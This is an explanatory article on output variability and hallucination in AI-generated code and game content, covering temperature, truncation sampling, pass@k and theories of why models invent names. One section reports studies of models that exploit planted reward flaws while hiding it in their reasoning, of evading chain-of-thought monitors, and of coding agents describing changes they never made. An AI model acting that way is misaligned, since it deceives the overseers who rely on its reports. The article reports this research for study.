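# Output variability and hallucination in AI-generated code and content for interactive software, and how developers curate it

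## How a language model produces code and content for interactive software

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage called the prompt, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, draws one, appends it and repeats the process. Developers of games, simulations and educational software use these models to write program code, to draft levels, dialogue and quiz questions, and to produce new material while someone is playing. The same prompt can give different results, and some results break the rules of the surrounding program or refer to things that do not exist. Variety is often welcome, since a designer may want ten versions of a line to choose from. Errors take time to fix, and one that reaches a player can spoil the game.

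### Three uses, and who can catch an error in each

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts several hundred systems by what happens to the model's output. Three kinds of use matter most here, and they differ mainly in who sees the output before it takes effect.

The first is code written during development. The company Playco connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a game engine (the software that runs a game's graphics, physics and scripts) through a tool named Playbot. Playco reports building three themed, playable prototypes this way from a single "grey-box" game, which has plain shapes in place of art. Such code goes through several checks before it reaches players. In a language such as C#, the compiler rejects a call to a missing method, but in JavaScript the same error can go unnoticed until that line runs. Automated tests catch some wrong behaviour,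 and developers catch more by playing the build.

The second use is drafting content during development for people to review. Ghostwriter, a tool from the publisher Ubisoft, drafts lines of dialogue, and writers select among them. A compiler cannot detect a line that contradicts the plot, so writers must catch such errors themselves. How well they do this depends on how much they know about the game and how many drafts they have to read.

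In run-time generation, the third use, the software produces content during play without a developer reviewing it first. *Large Language Models in Game Development* (Johnson, Thethi and colleagues, 2026) describes *Wizdom Run*, a student-built role-playing game that turns a player's study notes into multiple-choice questions. Correct answers restore the mana that spells consume. Only the player or a validator, an automatic check that accepts or rejects output, can catch a bad question. *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* (2025) raises the same problem for stories generated in real time, where a narrative designer cannot step in, and suggests using a second language model as the judge.

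The type of output alone does not determine how a system is used. GROMIT, a research system, generates and compiles code for the Unity engine while the game runs, so no developer reviews the code. CALYPSO also works during live tabletop sessions, but a human Dungeon Master reads its suggestions and decides what the players hear. The consequences of an error vary too. Luo and colleagues note that a weak line of dialogue may only briefly disrupt a character, whereas a malformed quest condition can block the player's progress and a wrong rule can change strategy for the rest of the game. For that reason, some run-time systems restrict the model to a small command language. In IF:CARGO, players state rules in ordinary words, a model translates them into commands, and the engine validates each command before executing it.

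### Tokens, logits and temperature

The fragments that a model handles are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. They need not be language at all. MarioGPT, which generates Super Mario levels, writes each level as a sequence of tiles. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a function named the softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With a temperature T, the probability of token i is

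p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. Temperature is a number that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. The reason is visible in the ratio between two tokens, exp((z_i − z_j) / T): a small T magnifies the gap between their logits and a large T shrinks it. The ranking of the tokens never changes.

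Suppose a developer has asked for a script in which an arrow hurts an enemy. The model has produced "enemy." and a method name must come next. For simplicity, assume that each name is one token and that only three names are possible, with logits 4, 3 and 1.

| Method name | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeDamage | 4 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| ApplyDamage | 3 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
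| ReduceHealth | 1 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Temperature controls how far the draws stray from the model's ranking, but it adds no knowledge of the project. Lowering it can therefore reduce or increase errors, depending on which method the project defines. If the project's enemy class defines only TakeDamage, the chance of calling a missing method is about 12% at T = 0.5, 29% at T = 1 and 45% at T = 2. If the class defines only ReduceHealth, the model picks the wrong name 99.8% of the time at T = 0.5, compared with about seven draws out of eight at T = 2.

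Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here TakeDamage. A temperature setting of zero means greedy decoding, because the temperature formula would otherwise divide by zero. In principle, the same prompt then always gives the same output, but in practice results can differ. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, cites measurements in which changing only the inference software changed models' benchmark scores under greedy decoding. La Rosa also reports that vendors and inference software usually default to temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so most users who never change the setting are sampling.

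### Discarding unlikely tokens before the draw

Most systems can combine temperature with a truncation rule. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a board divided into one piece per token, each sized in proportion to its token's probability. Temperature resizes the pieces. Truncation removes the smallest ones, and renormalisation then enlarges the rest to fill the board again.

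Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, it excludes ReduceHealth at every temperature, and at T = 1 the probabilities of the other two names rise to 0.73 and 0.27. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that a fixed k can admit gibberish when one token has nearly all the probability and exclude good options when many tokens are about equally likely.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the set varies. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, the first two names have a combined probability of 0.96, so the set excludes the third, ReduceHealth. At T = 2, the first two total only 0.88, so the set includes ReduceHealth.

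Min-p sampling drops any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's probability (*Control the Temperature*, 2025). With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff at T = 1 is about 0.07, which excludes ReduceHealth, whose probability is 0.04. At T = 2, the cutoff falls to about 0.055 and the probability of ReduceHealth rises to 0.12, so it is kept.

The main purpose of these rules is to deal with the tail, the thousands of tokens that each have almost no chance of being chosen. The example with three names has no tail. If it also included 50,000 unsuitable tokens, each with a logit of −10, they would share about 3% of the probability at T = 1. At T = 2 they would share 96%, and the output would turn to nonsense. A top-p cutoff of 0.95, applied after the temperature, would then help very little, because it would have to admit most of the tail to reach 95%. Min-p would remove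 the whole tail, because every token in it has less than a thousandth of the most likely token's probability. Real distributions are less tidy, but the arithmetic explains why min-p was designed for high temperatures.

The order in which temperature and truncation are applied also matters. La Rosa explains that top-k keeps the same tokens in either order, while top-p and min-p may keep different ones. In the three-name example at T = 2 with top-p at 0.95, applying temperature first leaves ReduceHealth a 12% chance, while truncating first removes it and leaves the other two names at 62% and 38%. The widely used program llama.cpp truncates first by default, so the same settings can produce different behaviour in another program.

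### How small risks add up

A model writes a script through many such draws. If each of 200 steps has an independent 0.5% chance of producing a wrong token, the chance of no wrong tokens is 0.995^200, or about 37%. At 400 steps it is about 13%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally analyzes the strictest version of this case, in which one wrong token ruins the output and nothing later can repair it.

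Each part of that calculation simplifies. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that tokens differ greatly in risk. They draw on studies of ordinary text in which only some 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and propose splitting the calculation in two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens among them, and e_key and e_non are the two error rates. In code, a method name is a plausible key token and a closing bracket is not. If all the risk is in 20 key tokens out of 200, at 5% each, the chance of a clean script is 0.95^20, about 36%, which is practically the same as before. Longer scripts fare better than the simple formula predicts if, as Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise, key decisions grow more slowly than text does. A 400-token script that still has only 20 key tokens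 would keep its 36% chance, while the simple formula gives 13%.

Errors also cluster. Once a model has produced ApplyDamage, the arguments, the comment and the next call tend to fit ApplyDamage, so one bad choice leads to a run of wrong tokens. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more scripts free of errors but puts more errors in the faulty ones. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that their model is a synthesis of other work, and nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

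The simple formula also leaves out the model's ability to correct its own errors. In an account cited by Luo and colleagues, an Anthropic engineer reports that Claude Fable 5.2 generated the first version of *Saltline*, a first-person shooter that runs in a browser, from one prompt in about eight hours without human feedback. A program of that size takes many thousands of tokens, so if errors were independent, uncorrected, and occurred at a rate of 0.5% per token, it would have had practically no chance of running. Either the error rate at the decisive tokens is now far lower, or the model corrects many errors along the way, and probably both.

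### Hallucination, bugs and harmless variation

A hallucination is output that seems plausible but conflicts with facts outside it, such as which libraries exist or what the project contains. An ordinary bug or a difference between two runs can look like one at first.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) distinguish hallucinations from bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it is grounded in. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is a bug because the algorithm is real and needs only a small correction. Code that imports torchtext.secure_tokenizers is a hallucination because that module does not exist and debugging cannot create it. The distinction is less clear when a model uses a real function that does not suit the purpose. Dasu and colleagues count this as a bug if the function could meet the requirement under some reading,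 and as a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks.

Variation is harmless when every version works. One run may name a variable "hp" and another "health", or they may time an attack with different engine features, and both scripts may run correctly. Comparing texts is therefore a poor way to find errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early code model Codex, scored generated programs by their textual similarity to a reference solution and found that working and failing programs got heavily overlapping scores. The researchers judged programs by running tests instead.

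Whether generated content counts as a hallucination usually depends on the facts of the game world. If a writer asks for rumours about a haunted village, the model can acceptably invent one, but the same text is a hallucination if the finished dialogue sends the player to that village and it isn't on the map. Luo and colleagues describe a quest generator that builds each task from a graph of the game world, which keeps the tasks consistent with that world, although the dialogue written around them can still mention objects or places that aren't in it.

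### Kinds of code hallucination

Most hallucinations in the literature fall into three classes, based on *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). That study examined the output of six models on 230 Python tasks from real projects.

- Invented names: the code refers to a package, function or parameter that does not exist anywhere. One model called Python's datetime.timedelta with a parameter "year", which the function does not have. An invented package is the most dangerous member of this class, because an attacker can register the name and fill it with malicious code.
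- Conflict with the project's own code: the code would be reasonable elsewhere, but this project lacks what it relies on. One model called generate_default_schema() in a project whose function has the name generate_default_observer_schema_dict(). The ApplyDamage call is of this kind.
- Conflict with the request: everything the code refers to exists, and it does something other than what the developer asked for, such as ignoring a time zone that the task description specifies.

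The classes need different checks. Software can look up a package in a public registry and a method in the project's files. Noticing a departure from the request takes a person who knows what was requested, or a test written from the request beforehand.

In Zhang and colleagues' sample, conflicts with the request made up 44% of hallucinations, factual errors about libraries, functions and technical standards 32%, and conflicts with the project 25%. The models were small or old by present standards (the best known was GPT-3.5), so these shares are out of date. They also depend on how hallucination is defined, which varies between studies. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, count only code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed, and exclude syntax errors. Voronkova, Trofimov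 and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, count any code that fails to solve the problem, arguing that only the outcome matters in practice. About 78% of the incorrect programs in their data had logical errors, most of which would be plain bugs by the debugger test. Two studies of the same model can therefore report hallucination rates that differ several-fold.

Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to merge the schemes in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, which surveyed 60 papers, 36 of them on code and the rest on language models in general. They define a code hallucination as output that looks correct in syntax or even in meaning but relies on fabricated, non-existent or unsupported elements. They attribute it to the model's overconfident inference under uncertainty, which is one of several proposed causes. They sort hallucinations by factuality (whether the code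 is right about libraries and the language), faithfulness (whether it follows the request) and compatibility (whether it will run in this environment). The scheme is useful, but it doesn't fit their definition well. Under faithfulness they list a model that produces bubble sort when asked for merge sort, although nothing in a working bubble sort is fabricated. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) adds invented requirements, which the other lists tend to miss. For example, a coding agent might silently drop duplicate refund requests although nobody asked for that rule. Dasu and colleagues also include false claims in comments and explanations, which don't stop the code from running.

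### Several candidates, and curation

Because each run can differ, a developer can ask more than once. Each output for the same request is a candidate. If one candidate is correct with probability p and the draws are independent, the probability that at least one of k is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independently sampled candidate has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five is correct. Strict greedy decoding makes all five candidates identical, so the extra four don't improve the chance of success. If the model has not learned the right method name, p is close to zero and generating more candidates hardly helps.

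Because p is unknown, pass@k has to be estimated. Chen and colleagues generate at least k candidates for a task, count the correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where n is the number of candidates and c the number correct. This is the chance that a random selection of k candidates contains at least one correct one. Substituting c/n for p in the simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives a result that is too low on average. With 3 correct out of 10 and k = 5, the first method gives 92% and the second 83%.

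Averaging success rates over tasks causes an error in the opposite direction. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes a hypothetical workload where three quarters of the tasks succeed with probability 0.2 and one quarter with probability 0.8. The mean is 0.35, which would give a pass@5 of 88%. Calculating pass@5 for each group and then averaging gives 75%, because retries add little on the easy tasks and often fail on the hard ones.

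A high pass@k is of little use to someone who cannot tell which candidate is correct. Chen and colleagues note that the measure is equivalent to letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k candidates. Their fine-tuned model solved 37.7% of problems with one candidate and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose among 100. It solved 44.5% when they chose by the model's own average token probability instead, so most of the gain from sampling depended on the tests.

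Curation means generating, rejecting, choosing and editing output before anyone uses it. A validator usually does the rejecting. In one test of MarioGPT, a path-finding program with up to five attempts per level completed 88.4% of 250 generated levels. A designer using that program as a filter would never see the 29 levels it failed to complete. The designer would then judge whether the other 221 are fun, choose among them and make small edits, such as moving a pipe.

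When software generates content at run time, no person selects or edits the output, so a different measure of reliability applies. Milletarì and Kundu contrast pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. A developer who needs one good quiz question out of ten can accept a mediocre p. But if a game shows the player ten questions in a row, each with a 0.95 probability of being sound, all ten will be sound only about 60% of the time.

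## Why models invent code and explanations

A language model writes invented method names by the same procedure as real ones, so the question is why the invented names get a high probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical answer in two parts. Training on text makes some false statements likely even if every sentence in the text is true. Later, tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward models for guessing.

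### From judging to generating

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and its output comes to resemble that text statistically. Post-training then adjusts the model to follow instructions and, often, to make fewer false statements. The proof by Kalai and colleagues concerns pretraining.

It works by treating the generator as a judge. Take all plausible strings and divide them into valid strings V and errors E. Build a test in which half the items are valid strings, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model counts as accepting a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Call the share of items it misjudges err_iiv, for "is it valid". The share of false strings in the model's own output, err, then obeys

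err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the strings it accepts and their total probability in real text.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies errors in generation. If it accepts a false string, that string makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. This is the source of the factor of 2. If the judge rejects a valid string, it does so because the model gives that string too little probability. A calibrated model still assigns the right total probability to the strings the judge rejects. The valid strings among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of probability, so the rest of the total must go to false strings.

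Calibration is a reasonable assumption for a pretrained model. If δ were not zero, the model could lower its training loss just by scaling the probabilities of all accepted strings up or down together, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

With prompts, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. Suppose a library has many functions that programs call equally often, each with one real name and 500 plausible false ones. A model has learned 80% of the real names. For the other functions, it spreads its probability evenly over all 501 names. When it judges whether names are valid, it rejects the real name of every function it hasn't learned. Those names are 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model makes no other mistakes on the test and is perfectly calibrated. The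 bound is 2 × 0.10 − 1/500 = 19.8%, and the model invents a name 19.96% of the time.

When a model lacks the information it needs, it nearly always invents something, because it has to produce some output. Source code hardly ever contains "I don't know", as ordinary prose sometimes does. In practically every file the model was trained on, "enemy." is followed by a name, so the model supplies one too.

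### Facts seen only once

How often the judge fails depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Spelling does, and models seldom misspell words. Birthdays don't, since nothing about a person reveals the date. Kalai and colleagues model this second kind as arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. The useful quantity is then the singleton rate, sr, the number of facts that appear exactly once in training divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

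err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen once in a sample estimates how much probability belongs to items not seen at all. If a fifth of the calls in a collection of code involve functions that occur nowhere else in it, about a fifth of future calls will involve functions that are missing from it.

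With a singleton rate (sr) of 20% and 500 false names per function, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million training examples. With one million, it is only 8%, because the term subtracted for sample size is still large. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate close to sr, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in this setting.

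Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved a similar result for a setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers. In controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the collection, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations.

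Function names only partly fit the arbitrary-facts model. They follow conventions, so a model can sometimes deduce a name it has never seen, and the true minimum error rate may be lower than the formula gives. Developers also don't ask about functions in proportion to how often they appear in the training text, although the proof assumes they do. A studio that relies on an obscure plug-in often asks about rare functions and should expect more errors than average. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing their other simplifying assumptions, such as error-free training text and a single way to write each fact, would usually raise the error rate.

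The formula gives no information about popular functions, whose singleton rate is close to zero. But models also get popular things wrong. For example, people mention books and articles in many places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the work, that the model is at fault in such cases, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but the singleton theorem doesn't establish it.

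Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that innovation makes hallucination very likely whether or not a model is calibrated. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under their assumptions, more training data cannot eliminate the problem while the model keeps innovating. This matters for code because developers want programs that nobody has written before. But one of the assumptions is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is badly wrong for whole programs, because an unseen script built from real functions is far more likely to work than one full of made-up functions. It is much closer to the truth for the arbitrary part of a name.

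### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, a guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining scores higher. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%.

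Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found only one that gave any credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix faults in real software, gave none. Its tests either pass or fail, so a model gets the same score whether it reports that a function it needs doesn't exist or makes one up.

The 2026 version includes an experiment on how scoring affects the appeal of a safeguard. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard on, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The prompts did not mention any scoring rule. The scores below are averages per question.

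| Model | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Score if an error costs 1 point, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A company that selects models by accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, although it reduces errors in every case. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do. With the rule stated, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. When each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering.

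Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025) warned that a chatbot that often declined to answer would be a worse product for users. The strength of this objection depends on how much harm an error does. A wrong method name in C# causes one failed compilation, so a developer may well prefer a guess to no answer. A wrong answer key in a quiz that players see immediately is more serious, and skipping a question there does little harm.

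It is also unclear how much of the guessing comes from rewards. Naboulsi (2026) tested this on invented citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering predictions before collecting data. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated on the questions where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not. Ordinary obedience could also explain the overall rise, because post-trained models do what users ask, and users ask for sources. Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

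### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

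Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 22% of its answers were therefore wrong, and its hallucination rate was roughly 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but guessed much more often. It scores higher than Carbon if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Carbon scores higher once the penalty for each wrong answer exceeds about half a point.

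These rates can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. These figures come from an earlier set of questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

In the test, models answer factual questions, including some about software engineering, but don't write programs. A model that declines to name a function when asked may still write one into a script, where a refusal would leave the program incomplete. The 4% and 69% figures therefore don't measure the share of invented functions in generated code.

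The results do bear on a more radical objection to the incentive account. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind current language models. In their view, a transformer stores associations between tokens rather than facts, must always continue the text, and has no internal way to detect that its output is false. They argue that incentives can change only the style of its errors. Their evidence is the Licensing Oracle, an external program they built that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain when the check fails. It prevented all false answers in their tests.

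OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* takes the opposite position, that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The measurements support OpenAI on this point. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other, and a model with a 4% rate has learned to produce it at mostly the right times. The Licensing Oracle experiments show that an external check works, but not that it is the only method that can. The disagreement matters little to developers, because a program that looks up each method name in the project's files is a small oracle of this kind and is useful whichever side is right about the cause.

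### Causes specific to code

Some errors in code occur because a model has learned several versions of the same software. The game engine Godot changed many names between versions 3 and 4. In Godot 3, a moving character was a KinematicBody2D, and a script passed its velocity to the function move_and_slide. In Godot 4, the class is CharacterBody2D, velocity is a property of the object, and move_and_slide takes no arguments. Training data contain plenty of both. If 60% of the relevant scripts are for Godot 3 and the prompt doesn't specify the version, a calibrated model will write the old form about 60% of the time, even if it has learned both versions well.

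The model may also mix the two versions. A script that declares a CharacterBody2D and then calls move_and_slide(velocity) runs in neither version, although both parts come from real code. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of error does not cover cases like the version problem, where the answer depends on context missing from the prompt. Naming the version in the prompt supplies that context, but it may not outweigh thousands of older examples.

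Regular naming causes a different kind of error. The Unity engine lets developers give objects tags and layers, and it has a function called GameObject.FindWithTag. It has no GameObject.FindWithLayer, but a programmer who knew only the first function would guess that the second existed. A model generalises in the same way. This often produces the correct name of a function that was rare in training, but where the library is irregular, it produces a false name that looks just as convincing as a real one. Package names are regular too, which helps explain why models invent packages. Several studies have measured how often they do this.

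The third cause is that a model has no information about a private project's files unless someone includes them in the prompt or gives it a tool to read them. Whether the project's enemy class has a method called TakeDamage or ApplyDamage is an arbitrary fact that appears nowhere in the training data. The model therefore has to guess, and its training on other projects only makes the guess more fluent.

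Supplying the missing facts should therefore help more than rewording the request, and some evidence from industrial software supports this. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on data from heating and cooling systems, where it had interpreted the same abbreviation differently from one session to the next. They compared five ways of changing the prompt, with 100 runs each, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers against those from the plain prompt. It rated the new answer better in all 100 runs when the prompt included a structured registry of the equipment, and in 77 when it included a glossary. Splitting the task into two steps, first extracting facts and then writing, gave a better-rated answer in only 34. GPT-5 had no known correct solution to check against, so these figures measure its preference and not the number of errors. In a game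 project, the equivalent would be a list of the classes and methods that exist.

### Why a lower temperature cannot fix a wrong first choice

A lower temperature reduces errors only when the model already ranks the right token first, as in the earlier arrow script example. If two of the logits in that example were swapped, the invented name ApplyDamage would have the highest, 4, and the real name TakeDamage would have 3. ReduceHealth, which is also missing from the project, would keep its 1.

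| Temperature | Chance of a missing method | Chance that at least one of five candidates is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 47% |
| 1 | 74% | 78% |
| 2 | 67% | 87% |

Lowering the temperature makes the error more likely and harder to notice. At T = 0.2 the model writes ApplyDamage more than 99% of the time, so a developer who runs the prompt twice will almost always get the same answer and may take the agreement as a sign of reliability. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, which accepts an answer when two attempts agree, would accept this one. Freeman and colleagues note more generally that a low temperature reduces variation between runs but cannot prevent errors caused by missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model.

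Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. At T = 2, two draws out of three are still wrong, and every other token in the script is also more likely to be wrong. New information helps if it changes the ranking. If the prompt includes the file that defines the enemy class, and this raises the logit of TakeDamage from 3 to 6, the chance of calling a missing method falls to 12% at T = 1 and 2% at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature now helps because the correct method ranks first.

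### Explanations are generated text too

Models also explain their code in comments, commit messages (short notes that record what a change does) and displayed reasoning. The same process produces the explanation and the code, so the explanation tends to fit a call to ApplyDamage whether or not the method exists. An explanation can be wrong about the code or about how the model arrived at it. A reader can check the first against the files, but the second is much harder to check.

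*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied the second problem by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. The six kinds of hint included a user's stated opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the displayed reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is faithful.

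The same team then trained a model in environments where a planted flaw let it earn reward for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Sometimes it wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. A coding agent could similarly write code to satisfy a faulty test and then describe the result as a proper fix.

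Rates are far lower when nobody plants a cue. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that consistently answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, must be rationalising at least once. They found such contradictions in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Contradictions are only one sign of rationalising, so these low figures don't disprove the high ones from the hint experiment, which used two of the same models.

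Task difficulty also matters. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that accompanies an answer it could have given anyway. When the model needs the reasoning, the decisive steps tend to appear in the text because the model depends on writing them down. It doesn't need written reasoning to use a hint that gives away the answer to a multiple-choice question. Displayed reasoning about a hard bug may therefore be more informative than a one-line justification of a method name. The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to current ones.

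Descriptions of code changes are easier to test because the change is on record. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) compared generated text with the changes it was meant to describe or assess. About 20% of commit messages and 50% of code review comments contained hallucinations. The gap makes sense because a commit message mostly restates the change, whereas a review comment has to make claims about the surrounding program, which the model may not have been given.

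Coding agents seem to do better when they describe their own work. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They annotated 974 by hand and found serious mismatches between description and code in 406, or 1.7% of the whole collection. The true share may be higher, since they did not read the rest by hand. The most common fault, in 45% of the mismatched requests, was describing changes the agent had not made. Projects accepted 28% of the mismatched requests and 80% of the others. Reviewers evidently catch many such cases, though some say in surveys and interviews that plausible explanations have misled them.

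Asking a model to support its claims can make it fabricate more. In Naboulsi's experiment, a request for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in most models that had only been pretrained, a difference of 48 percentage points between the two groups. A request for an equally long answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone did not explain the increase. The study did not cover programming, but a developer who asks for a link to the documentation of FindWithLayer is making the same kind of request. The link is useful only if the developer opens it and finds the function there.

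## Controlled experiments on temperature, diversity and correctness

The best temperature depends on how many candidates a developer can generate and check. Suppose a studio has two coding tasks. At a low temperature, a model solves task 1 with probability 0.9 and never solves task 2. At a higher temperature, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. The table gives the chance of getting at least one correct candidate, averaged over the two tasks. In the last column, the model generates one candidate at the low temperature and the rest at the higher one.

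| Candidates per task | Low temperature | Higher temperature | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The low temperature nearly always solves task 1 within two tries, but more tries don't help because it still can't solve task 2. The higher temperature does worse on task 1 at first but has a 65% chance of solving task 2 within ten tries. Mixing the two temperatures is best only with exactly two tries, and then by less than two percentage points.

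### Success curves with a single peak

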